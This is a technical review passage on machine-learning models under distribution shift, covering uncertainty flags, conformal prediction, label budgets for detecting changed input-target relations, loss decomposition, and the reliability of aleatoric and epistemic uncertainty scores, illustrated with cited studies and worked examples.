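Kotla (2026), in *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Lab-to-Track Thermal Transfer in EV Motorsport Powertrains*, tested a flag for battery-heating predictions outside the laboratory. The study trained 20 random forests on 22,989 measurements of a lithium-ion cell that ran through a simulated city drive at room temperature. The forests used current, voltage, power and the recent variance of power to predict the change in cell temperature from one time step to the next.

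The flag used a data-side signal, the standard deviation of the 20 predictions. Kotla set the threshold at the signal's 95th percentile on the laboratory data, then applied the flag to a simulated highway drive at 45°C and to one driver's Formula 1 telemetry from 2023.

| Data | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, city drive | 22,989 | 5.0% |
| Laboratory, highway drive at 45°C | 21,891 | 9.3% |
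| Monza circuit | 33,253 | 65.6% |
| Silverstone circuit | 38,892 | 58.0% |

The first figure is 5% by construction. The forests were trained on those measurements, so they may agree more on them than on new data from the same drive. The shift may therefore not explain the whole rise to 9.3%.

The highway drive also has targets, so the flag can be checked against them. Kotla built 95% prediction intervals from the errors on the city drive, but on the highway drive they contained the target only 70.1% of the time. The other 29.9% of targets lay outside their intervals, but the flag marked only 9.3% of inputs. Even if every flagged input had a target outside its interval, more than two-thirds of such inputs went unflagged. Weighting the errors by an estimated density ratio raised coverage to only 72.4%. One possible reason is that p(y|x) changed along with p(x), since heat loss depends on how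 warm the cell already is, which is not among the inputs.

The dataset had no temperature channel, so Kotla calculated the target temperature changes from the current with a simple physical formula, taking two of its parameters from typical values in the literature. With these parameters, a constant current of 4 amperes, about the highest in the data, would eventually warm the cell by only 0.003°C. The results therefore help show how a flag behaves under shift, but they reveal little about overheating.

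The track data included no measured or calculated temperature, so Kotla could not determine how many predictions were wrong, how many errors the flag caught, how many alarms were false, or how often the intervals contained the true temperature. Kotla also derived the inputs by converting throttle, brake and speed into a load and rescaling it to the cell's current range, so the alarm rate partly reflects that conversion.

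Kotla compared the flags with what the driver was doing. At both circuits, braking made up about 7.5% of flagged moments and 16% of all moments, which is plausible because city driving has no long stretches at full throttle. But use of the movable rear wing was more common among flagged moments than overall at Monza, and less common at Silverstone. Flagging most inputs also does little to show which predictions to withhold. It is better read as a warning that the laboratory data do not represent racing, and the remedy is to record temperatures on a track.

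### Errors caught and predictions refused

In two medical studies with labels, flags caught a little over a third of the errors but withheld very different shares of the predictions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a rule withheld 18 of 1,000 predictions and caught 12 of the 34 errors. Yu and colleagues deferred the 235 least confident of 1,000 predictions about long stays and caught 82 of 222 errors, where random deferral would have caught 52. Both tests used past records, and neither involved a shift.

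When the inputs change, a model has to refuse more cases to stay accurate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model for gastrointestinal images detected only 41.7% of abnormal cases under shift. Keeping only the most confident quarter of its predictions raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 0.646 to 0.798, but sent the other three-quarters of cases to a person. The paper recommends choosing the threshold on labelled data from the deployment distribution.

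Withholding a large share of predictions sometimes improves accuracy very little. *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition* applied a classifier of muscle signals to a dataset with a differently placed electrode. Uncertainty was close to its maximum for every participant, and withholding half the predictions raised accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points.

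*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* combines data-side and target-side flags. It reports that when the system chose between two cancer subtypes, errors fell from 14 patients to fewer than 4, with about 15 abstentions. The abstentions account for only part of this drop, because the system also discards ambiguous parts of each slide and uses a more accurate classifier.

In a harder test, half the slides came from outside the model's scope. The conformal sets then contained the true label only 47.7% of the time, against a target of 95%. This is about what one would expect if neither subtype is correct for the added slides. A data-side check that caught 98% of the out-of-scope slides raised coverage to 93.1%, but it also rejected 13.1% of the in-scope slides.

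*Temporal distribution shift in real-world pharmaceutical data* (Friesacher, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) uses AstraZeneca's internal drug discovery results from 15 laboratory tests, kept in chronological order. Random splits of such data usually give a wrong estimate of how a model will perform on future compounds. The mix of compounds and the share with the desired property both changed over time, and pronounced shifts impaired the common uncertainty methods, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A threshold chosen on last year's compounds therefore needs checking against new measurements as they arrive.

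## When the relation between inputs and targets changes

Scores computed without deployment labels cannot detect a change in p(y|x) that leaves p(x) unchanged. A small example proves this for every such score.

### A reversed rule

Let the input x be uniform between −1 and 1. In training, y is 1 when x is positive and 0 when it is negative, and the model has learned this rule perfectly. Suppose the rule still holds in one deployment but is reversed in another, so y is 1 when x is negative and 0 when it is positive. The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 in both deployments, but the model's accuracy is 100% in the first and 0% in the second.

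A label-free flag depends only on the training data, the model, the deployment inputs and possibly some random numbers. Their joint distribution is the same in both deployments, so the distribution of the flag's output is too. A flag that fires 5% of the time when the model is always right also fires 5% of the time when it is always wrong. This holds for every possible label-free method, including kernel densities, ensembles, density ratios and batch tests, however much unlabelled data it uses.

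Accuracy also cannot be estimated reliably without labels here. An estimate of a is off by 1 − a in the first deployment and by a in the second. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is 50 percentage points or more. The inputs don't reveal smaller changes either. Reversing the rule only between −0.1 and 0.1 leaves the inputs the same but gives an accuracy of 90%. Knowing the class frequencies would not help, because half of all labels are 1 in every version.

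*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a less extreme example. Two independent features each follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and the target changes from x₁²x₂ plus noise to x₁x₂² plus noise. The distributions of the inputs and the target stay the same. Mougan and colleagues detect the change by comparing how much each feature contributes to the predictions of two models. But they train the second model on the new targets, so the method needs labels from deployment.

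### Assumptions that restore some power

Detection without labels is possible if an assumption rules out the reversed rule. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that unlabelled inputs determine the accuracy of every classifier if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible p(y|x), given the training distribution and the deployment inputs. It also proves that no single method works for every kind of shift, even when the shift can only be covariate shift or label shift.

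Suppose a factory sensor flags 90% of faulty parts and 30% of good ones, and half the parts are faulty. Predicting "faulty" whenever the sensor flags a part is right 80% of the time. The sensor flags 60% of parts in training and 84% in deployment. Under covariate shift, a flagged part is still faulty with probability 75% and an unflagged part is still good with probability 87.5%, so accuracy falls to 77%. Under label shift, the sensor's two rates stay at 90% and 30%, so 90% of the parts must now be faulty and accuracy rises to 88%. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, so determining whether accuracy fell or rose requires other information.

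The covariate shift assumption is plausible when people or instruments produce the label from the input alone, by a procedure that has not changed. One check is for the deployment labellers to relabel a sample of the training inputs. If they often disagree with the old labels, as the job coders from different institutes did, the assumption fails. Agreement supports it only for the kinds of input in the sample. The assumption can also fail if x omits a feature that differs between training and deployment, because this can change the relation between the remaining features and the label.

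**Label shift** is plausible when the class produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, and the measuring equipment stays the same. Under this assumption, *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses a classifier's predictions to detect when the class frequencies change. Unlabelled inputs can sometimes refute the assumption. No mixture of faulty and sound parts sets off the sensor more than 90% of the time, so a rate of 95% would show that something besides the class frequencies had changed. Unlabelled inputs can't confirm the assumption, because the inputs under the reversed rule look exactly like the old mixture and also pass this test.

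**A bound on how far p(y|x) may move** is a weaker assumption and gives a range for accuracy. In the credal set of Ariq and colleagues, η serves as this bound. If accuracy would be 90% under covariate shift alone and the label probabilities have moved by at most 0.05 on average, accuracy lies between 85% and 95%. Labelled data from earlier years or other sites can show how much the relation has moved before, though a new coding manual or a new fraud scheme could move it further.

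Other methods make different assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the class frequencies and a few features to change together, and proves when unlabelled data are still enough to determine the result. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a monitor based on disagreement between plausible models. It is meant to respond only to harmful shifts, but its guarantees also hold only under stated assumptions, and its detection rate varied noticeably between runs. In the reversed-rule example, D3M would raise an alarm exactly as often as if nothing had changed.

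### How many labels reveal a change

With labels, the problem becomes much easier. One label is enough to expose the reversed rule, since the model had never been wrong before. For a more realistic case, suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 15%. A team labels n randomly chosen deployment inputs and tests whether the error rate exceeds 5%. It wants a false alarm at most 5% of the time and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The usual normal approximation gives

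n ≈ [(1.645 √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 √(0.15 × 0.85)) / (0.15 − 0.05)]² ≈ 43.4,

or 44 labels. This is slightly optimistic, because errors come in whole numbers. With 44 labels, an alarm at five errors would sound too often when nothing has changed, and an alarm at six would catch the rise only 66% of the time. An exact binomial calculation gives 52 labels with an alarm at six errors. That rule has a false-alarm rate of 4.5% and detects the rise 81% of the time.

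Smaller rises take many more labels to detect. By the same approximation, a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 820. The labeled inputs must also be a random sample of all the inputs the model makes predictions on, including those where it is confident. If a team labels only flagged predictions, it will miss the errors that a changed relation causes among the rest.

Repeating the test increases the chance of a false alarm. With 52 new labels a week, the chance of at least one in 20 weeks is 60%. Some monitoring methods therefore control false alarms over the whole monitoring period. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) extends one of them to use unlabelled data as well. It estimates the error rate with predicted labels for many inputs, then corrects the estimate with a few true labels. If the predicted labels imply an error rate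 of 8% but understate the true rate by 4 percentage points on the labelled sample, the estimate becomes 12%. This method needs fewer true labels when the predicted labels are accurate. If only the relation between inputs and targets changed, the 8% would stay the same and the whole change would have to be detected through the correction.

### Splitting a drop into its causes

A higher error rate does not show what went wrong. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the rise in average loss into three parts. The difficulty is that old and new relations can only be compared at inputs that occur in both settings. They therefore define a *shared distribution* S, with density

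s(x) ∝ p_train(x) p_deploy(x) / (p_train(x) + p_deploy(x)),

which is high only where both densities are high. Write R_train(x) and R_deploy(x) for the model's expected loss at x under the old and the new relation. The rise in loss is then the sum of

1. E_S[R_train] − E_train[R_train], the effect of moving from training inputs to shared inputs
2. E_S[R_deploy − R_train], the effect of the changed relation on shared inputs
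3. E_deploy[R_deploy] − E_S[R_deploy], the effect of moving from shared inputs to deployment inputs.

Suppose half the people in the training data are young and half are middle-aged, while in deployment half are middle-aged and half are old. In training, the model is wrong about 5% of the young and 15% of the middle-aged. In deployment, it is wrong about 25% of the middle-aged and 40% of the old. Its error rate therefore rises from 10% to 32.5%. Of that 22.5-point increase, 5 points come from losing the easy young cases, 10 from the changed relation between inputs and targets among the middle-aged, and 7.5 from the old. The relation may have changed for old people too, but the training data contain no old people for comparison.

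To estimate the terms, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish deployment inputs from training inputs, as in density-ratio estimation. With equal sample sizes and a classifier output of c(x), training examples get weight c(x) and deployment examples get weight 1 − c(x). These weights never exceed 1, whereas density ratios can become very large. The first term requires only training labels and unlabelled deployment inputs, but the other two require deployment labels. The method therefore suits teams with enough deployment labels to evaluate a model but too few to train one.

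Cai and colleagues tested the method by using American census data to predict whether a person has a job. The table gives each term in percentage points, followed by deployment accuracy before and after a remedy.

| Training data → deployment data | Term 1: shared inputs | Term 2: changed relation | Term 3: new inputs | Remedy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education as a feature | 61% → 70% |
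| Only people up to 25 → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Train on more people of all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Mostly people up to 25 → all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |

In the first case, accuracy was 70% in West Virginia, and the changed relation accounted for three-quarters of the drop, with a standard error of about 1 point. The team had created this shift deliberately by omitting education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. Adding education as a feature and retraining on West Virginia data alone removed most of the problem. Here the method found a known cause, but real causes are usually harder to guess.

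The same analysis explains why aligning features did little to help on satellite images. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that aligned the features of old and new images. Alignment cut the two input terms from a combined 7.4 points to 1.7, but it raised the term for the changed relation from about zero to 5.3, so the total drop hardly changed.

Similar drops in accuracy can have different causes. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* by Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), the accuracy of a hospital readmission model fell from 70% on general patients to 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because the inputs differed. Diagnoses related to drug use contributed most, and over 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The accuracy of a public health insurance model fell from 84%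 in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relation between inputs and targets differed. Income contributed most, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states. Reweighting the old data could help with the drop in the readmission model but not the one in the insurance model.

### Finding the people affected

An average error rate can hide a large change in a small group. If the error rate rises from 5% to 15% for a tenth of the inputs and stays the same for the rest, the overall rate rises only to 6%. Detecting the change takes about 3,100 labels if the inputs are sampled at random, but only 52 if they all come from the affected group, which is hard to identify in advance.

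*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called SHIFT to search for such groups. The user chooses the smallest group and the smallest drop in performance worth finding. SHIFT uses one part of the labelled data to estimate where the loss has risen by more than that amount, and the rest to test whether the rise is real. It tests separately for input shift and for a changed relation. If it finds a group, it runs a second round of tests to find a few variables that could explain the drop.

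On another version of the insurance task, accuracy fell by an average of 13.7 percentage points from Nebraska to Louisiana. It fell by 19.4 points in a group containing about half the Louisiana data, which SHIFT had found by testing for a changed relation between inputs and targets. Updating the model only for that group, using demographic variables, raised AUC from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining the model for everyone gave an AUC of 0.730 and appeared to make some people's predictions worse. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so it is uncertain whether the targeted update is better.

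In a second case, a readmission model moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a group with 42% of the patients. SHIFT traced both kinds of shift to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted differently from their records. After Singh and colleagues corrected this, the test for harmful input shift was no longer significant. A difference in how hospitals extract a variable can thus alter both p(x) and p(y|x). Repairing the extraction was better than retraining, which would have hidden the fault.

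Such searches need many labels. In a simulation with 8,000 points per setting, where the relation changed only at extreme values of one feature, SHIFT detected the change 56% of the time, while two kernel tests detected it 26% and 6% of the time.

### Auditing the old model

Deployment labels can also restore a flag for single predictions. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, keep the old model and train a second one, the *audit model*, to predict whether the old model is right. It estimates

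r(x) = probability that the old model's label is correct, given x, in deployment.

The procedure randomly splits the labelled deployment examples in half, trains the audit model on the first half, and uses the second to set the threshold for conformal prediction. The audit model's inputs can include x, the old model's confidence and entropy, and distances to the training data. The audit model thus learns how much weight to give the data-side and target-side scores.

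With two classes, the old model's label gets probability r(x) and the other label gets 1 − r(x). Under the reversed rule, the audit model would learn that r(x) is 0 everywhere, and the combined prediction would always be right. With more classes, the method also has to estimate which label is likely when the old model is wrong.

Two of the paper's examples show why deployment labels matter. In both, labels are random in one region of inputs. Suppose there are five classes and the old model is perfect outside that region.

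| | More ambiguous inputs | Newly ambiguous labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels in training | 10% of inputs | none |
| Random labels in deployment | 20% of inputs | 10% of inputs |
| What changes | p(x) | p(y\|x) |
| Old model's accuracy | 92% → 84% | 100% → 92% |
| Can training labels reveal the region? | yes | no |

In the first example, a model can learn from the training data to assign those inputs a confidence of only 20%, and unlabelled deployment data show that these inputs have become more common. In the second, every training label in the region was predictable, so a well-trained model stays fully confident there, and nothing in the inputs indicates a problem. An audit model can find the region in both cases.

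Zhou and colleagues simulated the second example with 200 to 5,000 deployment labels, including the half used to set the threshold. They compared conformal prediction sets built from the old model, from a network retrained on the new labels, and from the audit model. All three kinds of set contained the true label about 90% of the time overall. The table shows how often they did so for the hard inputs, and then the average number of labels per set over all inputs.

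| Deployment labels | Old model | Retrained model | Audited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45%, 1.2 labels | 81%, 3.8 labels | 67%, 1.9 labels |
| 1,000 | 45%, 1.2 labels | 68%, 2.4 labels | 84%, 1.8 labels |
| 5,000 | 46%, 1.2 labels | 73%, 1.7 labels | 87%, 1.7 labels |

More labels did not help the old model, because a single threshold can reach 90% coverage overall while missing over half the hard cases. The retrained model did well with 200 labels only by listing nearly four of the five classes for almost every input. The simulated labels also seem to have been less random than described. If labels in the region were uniform over five classes, the old model's sets, which averaged 1.4 labels there, would have contained the true label 29% of the time, but the reported figure is 46%.

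The guarantee is narrower than these results. The sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average over the deployment distribution, however poor the audit model is. Ordinary conformal prediction has the same guarantee if it sets its threshold with deployment labels, but under the reversed rule it would meet the guarantee mostly by including both labels in its sets.

A second version of the method guarantees 90% coverage within groups defined by the audit score, such as predictions with a score of at most 0.7. With 1,000 labels, it covered 90% of the hard inputs in the simulation, and its sets averaged 1.9 labels. The guaranteed coverage is lower for groups defined by the *true* reliability. The drop is 1.1 times the share of all inputs that the audit model puts in the wrong group, divided by the share that belong to the group. If a group contains 10% of inputs and the audit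 model misplaces 2% of all inputs, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 68%.

Audited sets also covered unreliable cases better on tumour images, although 90% of those images came from the hospital that supplied the training data. If the relation between inputs and targets changes again after the team collects its labels, the coverage guarantees no longer apply.

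## Whether the two components measure what their names say

The remedy for an uncertain prediction depends on whether its epistemic or its aleatoric score is high, so a score that responds to the wrong cause leads to the wrong remedy. Both scores can be tested under covariate shift. If the inputs move into regions that the training data covers poorly and p(y|x) stays the same, the epistemic score should rise, while the aleatoric score should rise only where the labels for the new inputs are noisier.

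An average aleatoric score that stays stable under domain shift is weak evidence that the score measures data noise, unless it also follows real differences in noise. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 in a band where two classes overlap and 0.02 elsewhere. If the share of inputs in the band grows from 20% to 40%, the average noise rises by 70%, and a correct estimate has to rise with it. A model that assigns the same noise level to every input would show no change under this or any other shift.

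### A second cohort of Alzheimer's patients

One apparent success comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* by Hariharan, Gowda and Anala (2026). They developed a model on 2,039 participants in ADNI, a North American study, and applied it unchanged to 300 patients from another cohort, OASIS-3. The model forecasts three measures over five years, using a mixture of three normal distributions at each future visit. The aleatoric score is the mixture's variance, and the epistemic score is the disagreement among five models. The table gives each score on OASIS-3 divided by its value on ADNI.

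| Forecast | Epistemic ratio | Aleatoric ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of dementia | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Orientation in time and place | 1.21 | 0.98 |
| Volume of the hippocampus | 1.47 | 1.09 |

The model's diagnoses also got worse, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.883 to 0.749. So the epistemic score rose with the errors, while the aleatoric score barely changed, as the test requires.

However, OASIS-3 also had a higher share of patients with established dementia. On the ADNI test data, the epistemic standard deviation for the severity forecast was 0.96 for patients with dementia and 0.12 for cognitively normal people, while the aleatoric values were 1.29 and 0.58. If a tenth of the ADNI records had come from dementia patients instead of normal participants, the average epistemic score would have risen by about 18% and the aleatoric one by 8%, without any unfamiliar patients. These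 percentages are only a rough guide, because the figures by diagnosis do not average to the overall epistemic value that the paper reports. The higher share of dementia patients in OASIS-3 probably also raised the true noise, so an aleatoric ratio near 1 is not clearly correct.

OASIS-3 also lacks six of the cognitive scores the model uses, and Hariharan and colleagues filled them in with ADNI averages. They argue that this lowers the epistemic score, because the filled-in values never vary. The averages could also raise the epistemic score, since severe dementia with average cognitive scores is an unusual combination. Either way, the missing information makes the outcome harder to predict, and the model cannot detect that it is missing.

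The epistemic score is the variance of 200 simulated futures minus the average variance of the mixture at that visit. As the formulas are written, the subtracted part seems to cover only the randomness of the latest visit, which would leave chance differences from earlier visits in the score. For example, a random walk with ten steps of variance 1 has a total variance of 10, so subtracting the last step's variance would leave 9 as "epistemic" even if the model were known exactly.

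### Both scores rising together

*Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks for Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties* (Yi and Bessa, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in a common kind of network, which learns to output a mean and a noise variance at the same time. In one test, networks trained to count cells in images with 50 to 150 cells then counted them in images with 0 to 200. Outside the training range, the epistemic and aleatoric scores rose together.

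Yi and Bessa's own method trains three networks in sequence. The first learns the mean, the second learns the noise from the first network's squared errors, and the third, a Bayesian network, re-estimates the mean with the noise held fixed. According to the appendix, the method's noise estimate stayed stable outside the training range. But the main text, apparently describing the same method, says that both components rose and suggests that part of the increase was inflated noise.

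The true noise in these images is unknown, so neither account establishes which estimate was right. But the total uncertainty was too small. Yi and Bessa adjusted all prediction intervals to contain 95% of the labels in the validation data. In the shifted test, the intervals contained only 56% of the labels for an ensemble of jointly trained networks and 59% for an ensemble trained in sequence.

Several differences between the two studies could explain the results. The cell counts required extrapolation beyond the training data, whereas the two groups of Alzheimer's patients presumably overlapped a lot. Training does not determine the variance output in regions without training data. If the mean and the variance come from the same features, as in the jointly trained networks, an unfamiliar image can disturb both, while a separate noise network may happen to extrapolate more stably.

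A noise estimate that stays steady outside the training range can also be wrong. In a simulation by Yi and Bessa, the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.3√(1 + x²), and the training inputs end at x = 10. A correct estimate would have to rise by 40%, from 3.0 at x = 10 to 4.2 at x = 14. The jointly trained Bayesian networks overestimated the noise from about x = 8, where they still had training data.

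### Bias counted as noise

Noise estimates can also be too high without any shift. A network that learns a variance fits it to its own squared errors, and those contain more than noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use an earlier derivation to show that, where the prediction f̂(x) differs from the true mean f(x), the expected estimate is

σ²(x) + (f(x) − f̂(x))².

The first term is the true noise variance and the second is the squared misfit. (The formula in the paper's main text seems to count the noise twice, but the appendix has it right.)

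A straight line fitted to curved data shows the effect. Here y is x² plus noise with variance 0.01, and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With plenty of data, the least-squares line is flat at a height of one third. The last column of the table gives the variance between lines fitted to fresh samples of 1,000 points, which would be the epistemic uncertainty computed from an ideal ensemble of straight lines.

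| x | True noise | Squared misfit | Estimated noise | Variance between lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.0001 |
| 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.444 | 0.454 | 0.0005 |

At x = 0, the estimated noise is 12 times too high, and the lines agree almost perfectly. A user would conclude that the target is unpredictable there, although a parabola would predict it well. More data would bring the lines closer together without reducing the misfit.

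Under covariate shift the same model does worse. At x = 2 the line still predicts about 0.33 where the true mean is 4, but the variance between lines is only 0.002. A density score would flag this input, because it doesn't depend on the variance between lines.

Repeated measurements can separate noise from misfit. If the measurement errors are independent, two labels for the same input differ only because of noise, so half their average squared difference estimates the noise variance without any model. At x = 0 this would give 0.01 however badly the line fits. Few datasets have repeated labels, but Yi and Bessa used two that do: simulated materials with 100 repeated runs per test input, and face photographs with several labels each. On the photographs, the sequential method came closer to the true label distributions than joint training with the same Bayesian sampler (average distance 13.5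 versus 20.4). That distance also includes errors in the mean, so it doesn't test the noise estimate alone. The method is still subject to the bias problem, because its noise network is trained on squared errors and its derivation assumes that the misfit vanishes as the data grow.

### How much of the variance each method sees

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that each method captures only part of the variance. The members of an ordinary ensemble are all trained on the same data, so their disagreement reflects randomness in training but not the effect of which data were sampled.

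To measure the shortfall, Jiménez and colleagues simulated a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and changes slowly on the right, with a lot of noise. They drew 20 fresh training sets, trained ten networks on each, and used the variance of all 200 predictions as a reference. The table compares this reference with several methods' estimates from a single training set.

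| Method | Variance with 100 training points | Variance with 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble on the same data | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

The ordinary ensemble's estimated variance was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 data points and under a third with 500. Resampling the data for each member should in principle capture the effect of the sample, but it did no better. With 100 points, the ensemble's average bias was 0.147. Its square, 0.022, is three times the estimated variance. On the left side of the curve, the ensemble treated much of this misfit as noise and estimated little epistemic uncertainty.

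This matters for the Alzheimer's study, which describes its ensemble in two ways. In one passage, five models are trained on the same data with different random seeds, and in another, each model is trained on a resampled dataset. The first design could not show how the forecasts depend on which patients are in the training data.

Jiménez and colleagues advise checking the bias separately, using several methods side by side, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. The first two are sound, but the third conflicts with a result in their own table. The Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the trained weights, gave a variance of 4.2 for a curve that stays between −1 and 1. An epistemic score can be far too high as well as too low, and a user can't tell which from the score alone.

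### A benchmark with known answers

Real data don't come with true values for the two components. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated new targets by drawing a random function from a known distribution and adding noise of known variance. They then worked out which functions from the same distribution remained plausible given the training sample, and stored 1,000 of them.

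The true aleatoric uncertainty is simply the noise variance. For squared error, the true epistemic uncertainty of a model is

variance of the plausible functions at x + (prediction − their mean)².

The first term reflects the limited data, and the second penalises predictions that differ from what the data support. Suppose the plausible values at some input have mean 2 and variance 4, and the model predicts 3. Its epistemic uncertainty is 4 + 1 = 5. If the true value is 3, its excess risk, as NUQ defines it, is 0, but nobody could know that from the sample. A model that predicts 7 at the same input has an epistemic uncertainty of 4 + 25 = 29, although the variance of the plausible values is still 4.

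The benchmark covers three families of random functions (Gaussian processes, sums of regression trees and small neural networks) and four noise patterns. The training data either cover the whole input space or omit the fifth of the inputs furthest from the centre. Omitting these inputs changes the coverage but not the true noise at each input, which is the test set out at the start. With ten repetitions, this gives 3,120 tasks.

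Wizgall and colleagues compared 17 methods, including Bayesian linear regression, Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. They measured how well each method's aleatoric and epistemic scores ranked the test inputs by the true value of that uncertainty. Rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric score and from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic one. A variational Gaussian process (VLGP) and a version of SNGP with input-dependent noise did best on both. Every method's epistemic score followed the variance of the plausible functions more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, which supports the argument of Jiménez and colleagues that such scores miss bias.

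A method's two scores should be somewhat correlated, because noisy labels leave more functions plausible. In the benchmark, the true noise and the variance of the plausible functions had a rank correlation of 0.42. Critics have taken the frequent correlation between the two scores as a sign that the split fails. To allow for the expected correlation, Wizgall and colleagues subtract the true correlation from the estimated one.

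| Method | Correlation between its two scores | Excess over the truth, full epistemic uncertainty | Excess over the truth, variance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (NGBoost-NIG) | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.21 | +0.09 |
| SNGP | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 |

For the boosted trees in the first row, the two components rank inputs in effectively the same order. An evidential network, which learns to output a distribution over possible predictions, was also among the most entangled methods and among the worst at recovering the true epistemic values. For most of the others, the entanglement is modest if the aim is to estimate the variance. The ensemble was less entangled than VLGP and SNGP but ranked inputs less well, so low entanglement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

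Of the modelling choices, spectral normalisation had the clearest effect. For four methods that read the epistemic score from a single network's features, it raised the correlation between that score and the true values by 0.10 to 0.11. Strong weight decay, another form of regularisation, gave at most half that gain. Spectral normalisation made no difference for ensembles and dropout. It also helped much less in the image experiments described earlier, perhaps because distance is a better measure of similarity between rows of measurements than between sets of pixels. Parameterising the mean and variance outputs differently made the two components more entangled in some methods.

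Wizgall and colleagues also checked whether OOD detection can replace such a benchmark. They trained the methods on white wines and tested how well they detected red ones. Red wines differ greatly from white ones in chemical composition, so plain Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.98, and the methods' ranking closely matched the benchmark's. When they matched the red and white wines on distance, the agreement disappeared. Ensembles were now best, at up to 0.67, while VLGP fell from 0.98 to 0.53. A good OOD result therefore does not show that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well.

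The benchmark covers only regression. Methods did somewhat better when the true functions came from a family that resembled their assumptions, but the best and worst methods were the same for all three families.

### Failures with a planted cause

An older study, *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021), took a more direct approach by building datasets in which the cause of failure was known. It presented Risk Advisor, an ensemble of boosted trees that uses the training data to learn where an existing classifier goes wrong. Risk Advisor outputs an error probability, which represents the classifier's limits, and uses entropy to split its own uncertainty about that error into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

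Lahoti and colleagues planted one cause at a time:

- a linear classifier for two classes arranged in concentric circles, so that the model could not fit the data
- a cluster of points that appeared only in the test data
- two crescent-shaped classes blurred by random noise

In each case the intended score was high where the errors occurred. But Lahoti and colleagues judged this by eye from coloured maps. They mapped only the intended score for each dataset, so the maps can't show whether the other two scores stayed low. The error probability, for example, must also rise where labels are random, since any classifier is often wrong there.

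Risk Advisor does suggest a way to find misfit that looks like noise. Errors from misfit form a pattern that a more flexible model can learn, unlike errors from noise. A curve fitted to the residuals of the straight line would recover the parabola. The method requires labelled data from the region concerned, and it has few errors to learn from if the classifier has memorised its training labels.

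### Useful rankings from wrong values

Defenders of the split can reply that most decisions only require ranking the inputs. Wizgall and colleagues use rank correlation for this reason, and because the size of each component depends on the loss. The Alzheimer's study gives this reply some support. On OASIS-3, the 30% of records with the highest epistemic scores contained about 61% of the misclassified cases, about twice the share expected from a random selection. The scores are therefore useful for choosing which forecasts a doctor should review, even if they misstate the size of the epistemic component.

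The evidence is better for combined scores than for the separate parts. Risk Advisor adds up its three scores. When classifiers trained on white wine were applied to red, the sum ranked errors better than the classifier's own confidence for all four model types. The largest gain was for a neural network, where the AUROC for ranking errors rose from 0.57 to 0.75. When models trained on American heart patients were applied to patients in other countries, the sum did better than confidence for three model types but worse for random forests, at 0.72 compared with 0.75.

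In the straight-line example, the sum of the two components can be useful even though the components are mislabelled. The estimated noise plus the variance between lines ranks the three inputs correctly by expected error, because the total includes the line's misfit, even though it is counted as noise. The variance between lines alone ranks x = 0 as the safest of the three, although the line fits much better at x = 0.58. A rule that abstains when the total is high can therefore work within the training range, but a rule that collects data where the lines disagree most would start in the wrong place. At x = 2 the total is also unreliable, because it depends on how the noise estimate extrapolates.

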